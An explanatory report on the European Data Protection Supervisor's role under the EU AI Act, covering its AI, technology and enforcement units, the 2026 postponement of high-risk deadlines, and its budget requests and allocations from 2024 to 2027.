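# The European Data Protection Supervisor's units, staff and budget for overseeing AI

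## What the EDPS must do under the AI Act, and who decides its budget

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent authority that oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data and use artificial intelligence. It has overseen their handling of personal data for about twenty years. Its role in overseeing AI comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The head of the authority is also called the European Data Protection Supervisor.

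Each year the EDPS requests money and staff, and the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament decide what it gets. The EDPS argues that its resources have not kept pace with its tasks, while the Commission and the Council want staff numbers to stay level across all EU institutions. Judging that disagreement requires knowing what the law requires of the EDPS, from which dates, and how a staff request leads to a hire.

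### The older mandate

The EDPS supervises around 80 institutions, bodies, offices and agencies (the "EU institutions"), including the Commission, Parliament, the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. Its data protection powers come from Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which is similar to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) but written for the EU's own administration. The EDPS uses these powers to investigate complaints, order institutions to change their practices and advise on draft laws. In March 2024, for example, it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the regulation.

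The AI Act left all this intact, according to the EDPS's web page *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The two mandates often apply to the same software. If an agency ranks job applicants with an AI tool, for example, the EDPS can examine whether data protection law allows the agency to process the applicants' data in that way, and whether the tool meets the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban.

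As AI regulator, the EDPS has to cooperate with bodies that protect fundamental rights. It lists three: the EDPS itself, in its data protection role; the European Ombudsman; and the authority that oversees European political parties and their foundations. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, described the arrangement to a working group of Parliament in March 2026. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, said that his office was considering new rules of procedure for cooperation between its AI and data protection sides.

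The EDPS also employs the staff of the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. It pays them from its own budget, but under the GDPR they take instructions only from the Board's chair. Wiewiórowski said that the Board has no part in enforcing the AI Act. The EDPS's total budget therefore includes money for the secretariat that does not pay for any supervision of AI under the Act.

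Parliament and the Council adopt the EDPS's budget and jointly choose the Supervisor. The Supervisor's term is five years, and the EDPS dates Wiewiórowski's appointment to 5 December 2019. In October 2026 Ulrich Kelber, formerly Germany's federal data protection commissioner, complained that the Supervisor had spent two years as a mere caretaker and that Parliament and the Council could not agree on either a second term or a successor (Kelber, 2026).

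### The tasks under the AI Act

Articles 70(9) and 74(9) of the AI Act contain the core of the EDPS's new mandate. Article 70(9) makes it the competent authority for EU institutions that fall within the Act's scope. Article 74(9) makes it their market surveillance authority, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. Member states have to appoint at least two authorities each, as Parisini (2025) pointed out in *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs*, but the EDPS is the only one for the EU institutions.

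The term "market surveillance" comes from product safety law and fits a public administration rather awkwardly. The AI Act treats AI systems as products, and a market surveillance authority checks products that are already in use. It can demand documents, inspect premises unannounced, restrict or withdraw a system and impose penalties. To use these powers, the EDPS needs staff who can audit software and staff who can run a legal procedure. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, the EDPS's plan for 2026 and 2027, lists much of the groundwork as still to be done, including procedures for complaints and fines, criteria for inspections, a system for reporting incidents, and a way to approve and monitor real-life tests.

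A voluntary survey in 2025 found more than a hundred AI systems for the EDPS to check, either in use or under development. The high-risk uses were concentrated in recruitment and employment, and in policing, borders and justice. Some systems are hybrids, in which a member state supplies the data and an EU agency runs the system. The EDPS expects to need legal clarification before it can decide how to supervise these hybrids.

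Article 43(1) also makes the EDPS a notified body, meaning an independent assessor that tests and certifies a product before it goes into service. The EDPS has this role for three types of high-risk system that EU institutions want to use: remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. An institution can avoid this assessment where the Act permits it to check its own system. To assess the other systems, the EDPS needs engineers with testing skills and a procedure for appeals.

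It is awkward for one authority to certify a system and later police it. The EDPS acknowledges this and plans to separate the two functions where necessary. Separating them requires more staff, because an engineer who approved a face recognition system should not investigate it two years later. A large authority can absorb this easily, but a small one may have to hire two people with the same skill.

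Article 57(3) allows the EDPS to open a regulatory sandbox but does not require it to. In a sandbox, an institution develops and tests a new system under the regulator's supervision and guidance before putting it into service. Each project takes a lot of staff time. The EDPS started a pilot in 2025, partly to find out whether it could run a full sandbox "with its current technical and human capabilities", in Wiewiórowski's words. He added that demand from the institutions was strong enough that the EDPS felt obliged to help.

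Under Article 65(2), the EDPS sits as an observer on the AI Board, where member states' representatives advise the Commission on applying the Act. The role involves more work than "observer" suggests, and consists of meetings, legal analysis and written comments. According to Parisini's list, by April 2025 the EDPS was taking part in eight of the Board's groups, on subjects from technical standards to law enforcement. It is a full member of the group that coordinates market surveillance authorities.

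Finally, the EDPS may fine EU institutions. It must weigh factors including the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*. DATUREX's *Art. 100 AI Act* gives the maximum fines as €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and €750,000 for other breaches. Companies face much larger fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a breach of the transparency rules alone. The EDPS must still compile a proper case file for each fine and give the institution concerned a hearing. The proceeds go to the general EU budget, so the EDPS cannot use them to fund its enforcement work.

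### The timetable and its postponement

The AI Act's bans on certain AI practices took effect first, on 2 February 2025. Beforehand, the EDPS wrote to the EU institutions and asked them to look for such practices, stop any they found and report back. No institution reported any. The EDPS's power to fine began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Act's inspection powers.

Market surveillance and the duties for most high-risk systems were both due to start on 2 August 2026, but only market surveillance did. Technical standards and many of the national authorities were late, and on 7 May 2026 Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement to delay the high-risk duties. "Obviously, I cannot be happy about the postponement of the deadlines," the Supervisor told reporters that day (Schröter, 2026, *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor*), though he accepted that the law needed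 some real changes.

The final text kept the dates agreed in May. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the law on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
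|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | EDPS's role as competent authority; its power to fine |
| 2 August 2026 | Market surveillance powers; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
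| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of the EU's large border, migration and justice databases |

The delay applies to the institutions' duties and does not change the EDPS's powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) described the Commission's AI Office and national authorities starting enforcement on 2 August 2026. The EDPS's market surveillance powers took effect on the same date, because Parliament and the Council did not amend Article 74. The EDPS still called that role "upcoming" in its press release on the 2025 annual report. For now, it can enforce only the bans and the transparency duties, such as telling people that they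 are talking to a machine.

The EDPS also works as a notified body. Article 43 was not among the postponed provisions, but the duty to submit a system for assessment was postponed until December 2027.

Parliament and the Council also did not change the wording of Articles 43(1), 65(2), 70(9), 74(9) and 100, but they reworded the provision on sandboxes. A sandbox remains optional, but if the EDPS opens one, the chapter's rules for national authorities now expressly apply to it.

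The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, now has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Recital 31 of the new regulation leaves the EU institutions' systems with the EDPS, but a recital only explains a law and cannot override its articles. The EDPB and EDPS had recommended writing this exemption into the articles for legal certainty and independent supervision, but the legislators did not include it among the four exceptions in Article 75(1).

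The gap probably affects few cases. The EDPS supervises an institution that only uses a company's chatbot on either reading, because the AI Office's exclusive competence covers users only when they, or a firm in the same group, also provide the system. A dispute could arise only if an institution had developed both the model and the system. The Commission is the most likely to do so, and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would then be supervising it.

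### One budget year

The EU's financial year starts on 1 January, and work on the budget starts about a year earlier. Article 314 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the order of the steps and their deadlines. In practice, the early steps happen before their deadlines.

The EDPS first draws up its statement of estimates, which sets out the money and posts it wants for the following year and why. The Treaty deadline is 1 July, but the Commission needs the figures in the first months of the year. The EDPS works from common assumptions on matters such as pay, inflation and staff numbers, which the Commission gives the institutions in advance.

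The Commission then combines all the estimates into a draft budget, which is due by 1 September and usually ready by early summer. It may replace an institution's figures with its own, so the draft could contain four posts when the EDPS asked for ten.

Next the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopts its position on the draft by 1 October and can make further cuts. Parliament then has 42 days to respond. It can restore or add money and posts by amendment, which requires a majority of all its members, not just those voting. This is usually the EDPS's best chance to recover what it has lost. Wiewiórowski credited Parliament's help in the budget procedure with bringing new recruits to the unit that handles the AI Act.

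Unless the Council accepts all of Parliament's amendments within ten days, a conciliation committee meets, with equal numbers from Parliament and the Council. It has 21 days to agree on a joint text. Parliament and the Council then have 14 days to approve it, and Parliament's president declares the budget adopted. If conciliation fails, the Commission must present a new draft. If there is still no budget at the start of January, an institution can generally spend a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

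The budget figures for a given year can be what the EDPS requested, what the Commission proposed, what Parliament and the Council granted, or what the EDPS later spent. Parliament reviews the spending afterwards in the discharge, its yearly decision on whether an institution managed its budget properly.

The EDPS supervises the Commission under both mandates, and the Commission writes the draft budget that Parliament and the Council then negotiate. The EDPS also supervises Parliament and the Council, so it may have to investigate any of the bodies that decide its budget. The Commission's position is more delicate than theirs because a cut in its draft becomes the starting point, and reversing it takes a majority in Parliament and then the Council's consent. Even without acting in bad faith, the Commission could leave the EDPS short of staff by applying one staffing rule to every institution.

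The EDPS has some protection because the Commission does not have the final say, and Parliament and the Council can compare the draft with the EDPS's original request. Regulation 2018/1725 also obliges them, as the budgetary authority, to give the EDPS the staff and money its tasks require. However, the regulation sets no figure, so all sides can claim to be meeting that duty. When the legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, they promised the AI Office adequate resources and let it recover its enforcement costs from operators that break the rules, but they did neither for the EDPS.

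### Posts, contract agents and full-time equivalents

Besides money, the EDPS mostly asks for posts, which are positions authorised in the budget and listed in the establishment plan. Permanent posts are for officials, who normally enter through a competition and stay for a career, while temporary posts are for temporary agents, who have contracts. Parliament and the Council must authorise any post added to the plan, even if the EDPS could cover it with savings elsewhere.

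Contract agents are outside the plan. The EDPS pays them from a separate staff budget, so it can hire them without a new post as long as the money lasts. When posts are scarce, this is the quickest way to grow. But most such contracts in the EU institutions cannot run beyond six years, which makes it harder for the EDPS to build up rare technical skills.

A full-time equivalent (FTE) measures the amount of work, whatever the type of contract. One person working full time for a year is one FTE, and so are two people working half time. A contract agent who starts in July counts as half an FTE for that year.

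Mixing posts and full-time equivalents (FTEs) makes growth look larger or smaller than it was. Parisini, a policy officer in the AI Unit, put the unit's allocation for 2025 at seven posts in the budget and three redeployed FTEs. The three FTEs were moved from other work at the EDPS, so counting all ten as new staff would overstate the institution's growth. A new post also does not necessarily add a member of staff on 1 January, because the EDPS still has to fill it.

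## How the EDPS divides AI work between its units

Three units do most of the EDPS's work on AI. The Technology and Privacy Unit studies and audits technology under data protection law. The AI Unit, set up in October 2024, carries out the EDPS's tasks under the AI Act. The Supervision and Enforcement Unit handles complaints and investigations about personal data, whether or not they involve AI.

The last column of the table shows how many people the EU Publications Office's official directory, *EU Whoiswho* (2026), listed under each unit on 2 June 2026. The counts are only a rough guide to size, because the directory does not show who works part-time and may leave some staff out.

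| Unit | Law it applies | Main work on AI | People in the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Unit | AI Act | Prepares for inspections and certification; runs the sandbox pilot | 11 |
| Technology and Privacy Unit | Data protection law | Tracks new technology, writes guidance, audits IT systems | 17 |
| Supervision and Enforcement Unit | Data protection law | Advises institutions, investigates them and handles complaints | 27 |

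### The Technology and Privacy Unit

Luis Velasco heads the Technology and Privacy Unit, with Massimo Attoresi as his deputy. The unit is older than the AI Unit, and some of its work goes back to 2014, when the EDPS founded its network of privacy engineers. It already had three sectors on the chart that the EDPS updated on 1 November 2024, just after creating the AI Unit (EDPS, 2024). All three were still on the chart of 1 January 2026 (EDPS, 2026).

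The first sector, Systems Oversight and Technology Audits, checks how institutions use technology to process personal data, according to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It concentrates on the EU's large databases for borders, migration and policing. In December 2025, for instance, the EDPS audited Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers. The sector also receives the institutions' reports of data breaches.

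Technology Monitoring and Foresight follows new technologies and tries to anticipate their effects on privacy. Digital Transformation, which had an acting head in January 2026, manages the EDPS's own IT, so the unit has fewer people for oversight than the table suggests. The directory lists five people in the audit sector and five in the monitoring sector.

Much of what the unit publishes is about AI. The 2025–2026 edition of TechSonar, its yearly report on trends, covered six technologies: AI agents that act with little human intervention, AI companions, automated exam monitoring, personalised learning, coding assistants, and confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it.

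The EDPS's TechDispatch reports each examine one technology in depth. The three from 2025 covered digital identity wallets, human oversight of automated decisions, and federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In the report on human oversight, the EDPS argued that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic. An institution that relies on those assumptions may add a human check that catches few errors.

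On 11 November 2025, the EDPS issued guidance on AI risk management. The 55-page document uses the method of ISO 31000:2018, an international standard for managing risk, according to the National Law Review's *EDPS Issues Comprehensive AI Risk Management Guidance for EU Institutions* (2025). The guidance recommends technical measures for fairness, accuracy, data minimisation, security and people's rights over their data. The risks under fairness include biased training data and overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

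The guidance applies to buying an AI system as well as building one, which matters because most institutions buy theirs. It interprets only data protection law, so an institution that follows all of it could still break the AI Act.

### The AI Unit

The AI Unit grew out of a plan that Leonardo Cervera Navas, the EDPS's Secretary-General and most senior official below the Supervisor, published in May 2024. According to Agence Europe's *Use of personal data by artificial intelligences dominated work of EDPS*, the plan had three pillars: governance, risk management and supervision. The EDPS created the unit five months later.

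Sonia Perez Romero has led the AI Unit from the start. In November 2024 she was its acting head and also head of the Secretary-General's office. The January 2026 chart listed her as head of the AI Unit "ad interim" and acting head of the office. By June 2026 the EU Publications Office's directory listed her only in the AI Unit, and Aikaterini Pouliou as a head of sector in the Secretary-General's office. Perez Romero therefore seems to have given up the second job. The directory gives her no title, so it is unclear whether she has become the unit's permanent head.

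The unit combines legal, technical and policy staff. Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires expertise in areas including AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and technical standards. Few people have expertise in all of these, so the unit needs several specialists.

In 2025 the EDPS recruited IT specialists for the unit and drew up a reserve list of contract agents with AI expertise, according to its *2025 Annual Activity Report*. Candidates on the list have already passed a selection, so the EDPS can hire them quickly when it has a vacancy. Across all its units and the EDPB secretariat, the EDPS hired 13 contract agents, five officials and one temporary agent that year. It also trained existing staff through courses on AI and certificate programmes in auditing AI and algorithms.

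The annual report's chapter on the AI Unit gives no headcount. The nearest substitute is the EU Publications Office's directory, *EU Whoiswho* (2025), which listed eight people in the unit in November 2025 and eleven the following June, after four had joined the list and one had left it. Parisini's figure for 2025 was ten. The gap between ten and eight would fit a unit that was still recruiting, but the directory may have been out of date.

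### What the AI Unit has built

The unit's first project was the AI Act Correspondents Network, which the EDPS set up in 2024 on the model of its older network of data protection officers. Each institution chose its own representatives. At the first meeting, in January 2025, the EDPS explained the AI Act's timetable and the roles it creates. At the second, in October 2025, the Commission's AI Office gave guidance on applying the Act. A third meeting followed in early 2026. The EDPS wants the correspondents to warn it early about new risks.

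In 2025, the correspondents helped the unit carry out its voluntary survey of the institutions' AI systems. The EDPS published preliminary results on 4 December in its *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* (2025). One aim of the survey was to encourage institutions to start listing their AI systems early, according to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*.

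The EDPS put the total at around 186 systems, in use or planned. The count of more than a hundred in its plan for 2026 and 2027 may leave out the planned systems.

The survey also found that institutions mostly used AI that others had developed. Generative AI was the most common technology, and many systems were still pilots. Some ran on an institution's own servers, others in a commercial or private cloud, and many in a mixture of the two. An inspector may therefore need access to a supplier's documents or servers as well as the institution's. Institutions later told the EDPS that they were also exploring AI agents.

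The total is probably too low because institutions could decline to answer and were reporting to the authority that would later inspect them. The survey would also have missed tools that staff use without permission. Wiewiórowski wrote a blog post about such tools in June 2026, and the EDPS warned of "regulatory blind spots" in a summary of the post that Europrivacy reposted.

The sandbox pilot is at an earlier stage. The EDPS announced it at the correspondents' meeting in October 2025 and planned to run it in 2026. Institutions propose systems, and the EDPS gives priority to those that are common or strategically important, carry higher risks, raise new legal questions or offer lessons that other institutions can reuse. The unit should learn more from the hard cases these criteria favour, but each project will take more staff time.

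The unit began developing its enforcement procedures in 2025 and had not finished them by March 2026. It may therefore have gained the power to inspect in August 2026 before the procedures were ready, though this is less serious because the high-risk duties were delayed.

The EDPS also plans a "Centre of Excellence" for trustworthy AI, which would be a set of research duties for some existing staff. They would follow AI research, turn lessons from the sandbox into guidance, and look for tools to audit AI systems. This overlaps with the Technology Monitoring and Foresight sector, which already follows AI. The EDPS could save time by sharing that research between the units, as long as it keeps their casework separate.

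### Keeping the roles apart

The EDPS's two roles under the AI Act can conflict with its data protection role and with each other. For example, an institution that hands documents to AI inspectors needs to know whether data protection investigators can use them too. Wiewiórowski said his office was considering rules of procedure, which could settle this.

The conflict between certification and inspection is more serious. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent and impartial, but an EDPS inspector who finds a fault in a system the EDPS certified may be exposing a colleague's mistake.

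The sandbox raises a similar problem, because the AI Unit may later inspect a system it has advised on. An institution that expects such an inspection may be less frank about the system's weaknesses.

The AI Unit has been separate from the data protection units since it began, and the EDPS published its plan for 2026 and 2027 expressly as a market surveillance authority. The EDPS must also follow the AI Act itself. Its own AI correspondent works in a different unit, Governance and Internal Compliance, and helped answer the AI Unit's questions about the EDPS's systems.

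The AI Unit shows less sign of separation internally. The January 2026 chart shows no sectors within it, and in March the EDPS had yet to separate market surveillance from certification. Splitting the unit's eleven people evenly would leave five or six on each side, too few for both sides to have every kind of expertise.

The units are also separate only below the top of the organisation, since they all answer to the same Secretary-General and Supervisor. For more than a year, the head of the AI Unit also ran the Secretary-General's office. Staff move between units too. A former head of the data protection audit sector appears to have joined the AI Unit by late 2025. Audit experience is valuable for AI inspections, but anyone who moves between units may have to stay out of cases they handled before.

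### How a recruitment system would pass through the units

Suppose an EU agency buys software that ranks job applicants. The table shows which EDPS unit could deal with it at each stage. "Documented" means the EDPS has described the task as that unit's work, and "inferred" means the unit's role follows only from its general duties or its place on the chart.

| Stage | Who could deal with it | Basis |
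|---|---|---|
| The agency assesses risks to applicants' data | Technology and Privacy Unit, through its guidance | Documented |
| The agency asks for advice on data protection | Supervision and Enforcement Unit | Documented |
| The agency proposes the system for the sandbox | AI Unit | Documented; that the unit would accept it is inferred |
| An applicant complains about the use of personal data | Supervision and Enforcement Unit | Documented |
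| An applicant complains of a breach of the AI Act | AI Unit | Documented as a task; the procedure was unfinished in March 2026 |
| The EDPS audits the software under data protection law | Technology and Privacy Unit | Inferred, because its audits focus on large databases |
| The agency reports a leak of applicants' data | Technology and Privacy Unit | Documented |
| The EDPS orders the agency to change or stop using the system | The Supervisor, on a unit's proposal | Inferred |

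The recruitment software would be a good candidate for the sandbox, since recruitment is a common high-risk use and other agencies could apply what is learned. The AI Unit would not have to certify the software, because it only has to certify biometric and emotion recognition systems.

The AI Act's duties for recruitment systems start in December 2027. If the agency begins using the software before then, the later deadline for older systems could give it until August 2030 to comply. Data protection law applies from the first day of use, so the two data protection units can do more about this software than the AI Unit can for at least the next year.

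The most difficult case is a rejected applicant's complaint that the ranking was unfair. The Supervision and Enforcement Unit has relevant experience because the EDPS already handles complaints about access to selection board records. It could examine whether the agency used the applicant's data fairly and lawfully. Once the high-risk duties apply, the AI Unit could examine whether the supplier had tested the software properly and whether the agency's staff were really overseeing it.

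Both units would need much of the same evidence. Without an agreed procedure, the agency could have to answer two sets of questions, and the applicant could wait while the units decide which goes first. A joint technical audit would avoid some duplication, but the EDPS would have to decide beforehand which findings each unit may use.

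## What the EDPS asked for and what it received, 2024 to 2027

The EDPS pays its AI Unit from the same budget lines as the rest of its staff. It has lines for officials' pay, contract staff, rent, IT and translation, among others, but none for AI. The yearly totals therefore show how the whole authority grew, and the AI share can only be estimated.

The EDPS's budget has three main parts, called titles. Title 1 covers the Supervisor and the EDPS's own staff, Title 2 covers its buildings, equipment and running costs, and Title 3 covers the EDPB. The table adds all three. Money counts as committed once the EDPS has taken on a legal obligation to spend it. Amounts marked "about" are calculated from percentages the EDPS published, and a dash marks a missing figure.

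| Year | Requested | Commission's draft | Granted | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | — | — | €24,329,460; 89 posts | €23,356,282 (96.0%) |
| 2025 | About €29.8 million (+22.66%); 22 more FTEs | €26,473,899; 89 posts | €27,083,875, later €26,973,970; 93 posts | €24,951,753 (92.5%) |
| 2026 | About €34 million (+27%); 26 more posts | — | About €30.7 million (+13.7%); 105 posts; 5 more contract agents | Year not over |
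| 2027 | — | €30.26 million | — | Year not started |

### 2024: two people for the AI Act

The EDPS's 2024 budget was 7.12% higher than the year before, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026). The budget paid for 68 posts at the EDPS itself and 21 at the EDPB's secretariat. The budget title for the EDPB was €8.36 million, just over a third of the total.

The Commission earmarked two FTEs for the AI Act. In the introduction to its 2025 budget request, the EDPS wrote that these could cover only "very preliminary preparatory works in 2024" (European Commission, *Draft The Union's annual budget for the 2025 financial year*, 2024). The EDPS did not say whether the two FTEs were new posts or existing staff.

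The EDPS committed 96% of its 2024 budget. An annex to its activity report gives the overall rate as 98.23%, but that must be a mistake, because the same annex gives rates of 95.06%, 99.00% and 96.10% for the three budget titles, which combine to 96%.

### 2025: 54 tasks and a request for 22 people

The EDPS prepared its request for 2025 before the AI Act entered into force. It had counted 54 regulatory or supervisory tasks under the Act, such as setting up sandboxes, auditing large IT systems and handling complaints. It asked for 13 FTEs for itself and nine for the EDPB. It also requested budget increases of 24.57% for itself and 18.63% for the EDPB, which it calculated as 22.66% overall.

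The 13 FTEs were probably not all for AI. In the same introduction, the EDPS also cited the growth of agencies such as Europol, the rising number of draft laws it has to advise on, and new cybersecurity obligations. It did not say how many of the 13 were for each task.

Section 9.1 of the EDPS's statement of estimates listed the 54 tasks and estimated the resources needed for AI from 2024 to 2028. The Commission reprinted the introduction in its draft budget but left out section 9.1, so readers of the draft cannot check how the EDPS worked out a number of staff from the 54 tasks. The number of tasks alone is a poor guide to the workload, because some arise only when somebody complains or an institution wants a system certified, while others could take one person a whole year.

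In its draft of July 2024, the Commission proposed €26,473,899 for the EDPS. This was 8.8% more than in 2024 but about €3.4 million less than the EDPS had requested, and it included no new posts. The Commission adjusted all the institutions' estimates that year, not only the EDPS's.

Parliament and the Council granted the EDPS more than the Commission had proposed. The *General statement of expenditure* in the EU's 2025 budget shows €27,083,875 for the EDPS and four additional posts. Three of these were for the EDPS and one was for the EDPB, according to the post tables in the Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2025). A pay update for all EU staff in October 2025 reduced the total to €26,973,970.

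The EDPS did well compared with other institutions. Its administrative spending rose by 11.3% in the first 2025 budget, compared with an average of 5.9% for the others, and only the European Ombudsman's budget grew faster. The EDPS also gained four posts, the largest increase at any institution, while the institutions together lost 117.

The EDPS received far less than it requested. It asked for 22 FTEs and received four posts, although the numbers are not quite comparable because posts exclude contract agents. Its own budget for contract staff rose by about €460,000, or 20%, so it probably gained some contract agents as well.

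Parisini counted seven posts for the AI Unit in the 2025 budget, but the EDPS's establishment plan grew by only three posts. At least four of the seven must therefore have been contract-agent positions or posts that the EDPS already had.

### The 2025 increase without the EDPB

The 2025 total understates how much the EDPS's own budget grew, because the EDPB's share rose more slowly. Taking out Title 3 leaves the money for the EDPS itself:

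- 2024: €24,329,460 − €8,361,752 = €15,967,708
- 2025: €26,973,970 − €8,675,150 = €18,298,820

The increase is €2,331,112, or 14.6%. The EDPS had asked for 24.57%, or about €3.9 million, so it received roughly 60% of the increase it wanted for itself. The EDPB received an increase of 3.75% against a request for 18.63%, or about 20% of the requested increase.

Much of the 14.6% increase did not pay for additional people. The Commission's draft already included about €1.9 million of the €2.3 million increase, but no new posts. Its budget line for officials' pay rose by 11% for the same 68 posts, and pay rises, promotions and filling vacant posts could have contributed. The draft also added roughly €546,000 for other staff costs, which could have covered some contract agents.

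About another €242,000, about a tenth of the EDPS's own increase, was for allowances connected with a change of Supervisor that did not happen in 2025.

The EDPS's budget commitments, excluding the EDPB, grew by about 9.5%, from roughly €15.3 million in 2024 to €16.8 million in 2025. The EDPS had requested a 24.57% increase for 2025 and received one of 14.6%.

### A rough estimate of spending on AI

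The 2025 budget line for EDPS officials' pay came to about €142,000 per authorised post. At that rate, the eight to ten people in the AI Unit would have cost €1.1 million to €1.4 million over a full year, or 6% to 8% of the EDPS's own budget.

This estimate may be too high, because contract agents usually cost less than officials and some of the unit's staff joined during the year. It may also be too low, because it leaves out the unit's share of rent, IT and management. It also excludes AI work under the data protection mandate, which would not count as AI Act spending even if the budget had a line for it.

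The EDPS attributed the 2025 increase largely to its new responsibilities for AI and cybersecurity, together with the operational needs of its data protection work. By this estimate, seven additional people for AI would have cost about €1 million. The EDPS's IT line, which includes more than cybersecurity, rose by €177,000. Together, these are about half of the €2.3 million increase, so AI and cybersecurity probably account for a large part of it but not most.

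### 2026: twelve posts out of 26

For 2026 the EDPS asked for 26 posts and a 27% budget increase, citing the AI Act as a main reason. It received 12 posts, five contract agents and a 13.7% increase, which was about half of what it wanted but a much better result than the year before. The 2026 request may include staff the EDPS had asked for and not received in 2025, so adding the two requests together could count some staff twice.

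Seven of the 12 posts were for the EDPS itself, bringing its establishment plan to 78, and five were for the EDPB, bringing its plan to 27. The Court of Justice, which has more than 2,000 posts, gained six in the same agreement.

All 12 posts are for administrators, the staff category that includes lawyers, policy officers and engineers. The EDPS gained five posts at grade AD 6 and two at AD 8, so it was mainly hiring below management level. Establishment plans list grades, not tasks, and the EDPS did not say how many of the posts were for AI.

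The AI Unit could have gained at most seven posts and five contract agents, if none of the contract agents went to the EDPB. It probably gained fewer, since its listing in the official directory had grown by only three people by June 2026, although the EDPS could still have filled other positions later in the year.

The joint text records the negotiations line by line. The Council accepted the Commission's draft for the EDPS without changes. Parliament then proposed an extra €1.1 million for the pay of the EDPS's own officials and €675,000 for its contract staff. The Commission later revised its draft, moving €593,104 for staff from the EDPB's title to the EDPS's. The overall total stayed the same, but the part of the budget that pays for AI supervision grew.

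The final agreement set the EDPS's own two staff lines about €950,000 higher than the Commission's first draft. Parliament had wanted an increase of €1,775,000. Most of the €950,000 was moved from the EDPB. The final figures may slightly understate the gain, because the same agreement lowered most other institutions' main salary lines by about 1% to 2%.

Parliament proposed a further €929,900 for the EDPS's other costs, spread across eight budget lines including rent, translation, training and payments to outside experts. The final agreement kept the Commission's figure for all eight.

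The cut to training matters most for AI. The EDPS had €90,780 for further training of its staff in 2025 and spent a little over half of it. For 2026 it received €18,928, well below what it spent in 2025. The 2025 AI training is hard to continue on that budget unless another institution provides it or the EDPS moves money from elsewhere. The budget for outside experts also fell, from €30,000 to €15,000.

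The five contract agents did not come with a larger budget for contract staff either. The EDPS and the EDPB together had €4.15 million for contract staff in 2026, down from €4.49 million in 2025, though the 2025 figure may include money that the EDPS moved into these lines during the year. Some of the new officials may also have replaced contract agents, in which case the 12 posts and five contract agents would add fewer than 17 people.

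### 2027: a draft close to the 2026 level

The request for 2027 is harder to follow because the Council received the draft estimates of the EDPS (2026) as a restricted document, dated 26 March 2026. The Commission presented its draft of the whole EU budget on 10 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*.

On 4 September the Council accepted the Commission's figure of €30.26 million for the EDPS. The Council of the European Union's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) states that the Commission had reduced all the institutions' budgets. The EDPS must therefore have asked for more than €30.26 million, but it is unclear how much more.

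The 2027 draft appears to be a small cut. If the 2026 budget was 13.7% higher than either of the two 2025 totals, it was between €30.7 million and €30.8 million. The 2027 draft would then be 1% to 2% lower, before any pay rises. The Council's main text gave only a total for the EDPS, so it is unclear whether the cut would affect the EDPS itself, the EDPB or both. Some of the reduction could be due to one-off costs ending.

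The Council also accepted the Commission's establishment plans for all institutions and welcomed their "stable staffing levels". It gave no number for the EDPS, but the wording suggests that the Commission had proposed few or no new posts. A freeze at the 2026 level would leave the EDPS with 78 posts of its own, ten more than in 2024. Even if all ten extra posts had gone to the AI Unit, they would not have covered the eleven people listed in that unit in June 2026.

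Parliament could still propose changes at its first reading on 21 October. On 11 November, Parliament and Council negotiators provisionally agreed on €199.7 billion in commitments and €211.5 billion in payments for the whole EU, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). The Council approved the agreement on 23 November. Parliament then adopted the budget by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions, according to Votemap's *Final vote on the EU budget for 2027*, dated 25 November.

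These EU-wide totals do not show what the EDPS received. In the two previous years, the final budget gave the EDPS more than the Commission's first draft did, at least in staff, so its final amount for 2027 may be higher than €30.26 million.

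## Whether the resources are enough

For 2026 the EDPS received about half of what it requested. That alone does not show a shortage, because an authority can ask for more than it needs. A better test is whether the EDPS has enough staff for its legal duties, and much of its AI work has not started yet.

### The case for more staff

In its plan for 2026 and 2027, the EDPS wrote that it would have to supervise hundreds of AI systems in about 80 institutions. It called adequate staff, equipment and money a "prerequisite" for doing this effectively. AI changes quickly, so inspectors have to keep updating their skills and methods, and the EDPS still has all its data protection work to do.

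The EDPS also argues that weak supervision would slow the institutions' own use of AI. The argument is most convincing for biometric systems that need an EDPS certificate, because a shortage of engineers would create a queue. A short-staffed EDPS would delay most other systems only if institutions waited for its advice.

In February 2025 the EDPS closed its investigations into transfers of personal data outside Europe through Microsoft and Amazon cloud services. It cited "resource constraints", competing priorities and a pending court case on a related decision, and it may reopen the investigations. These were data protection cases, but many of the institutions' AI systems also run in commercial clouds.

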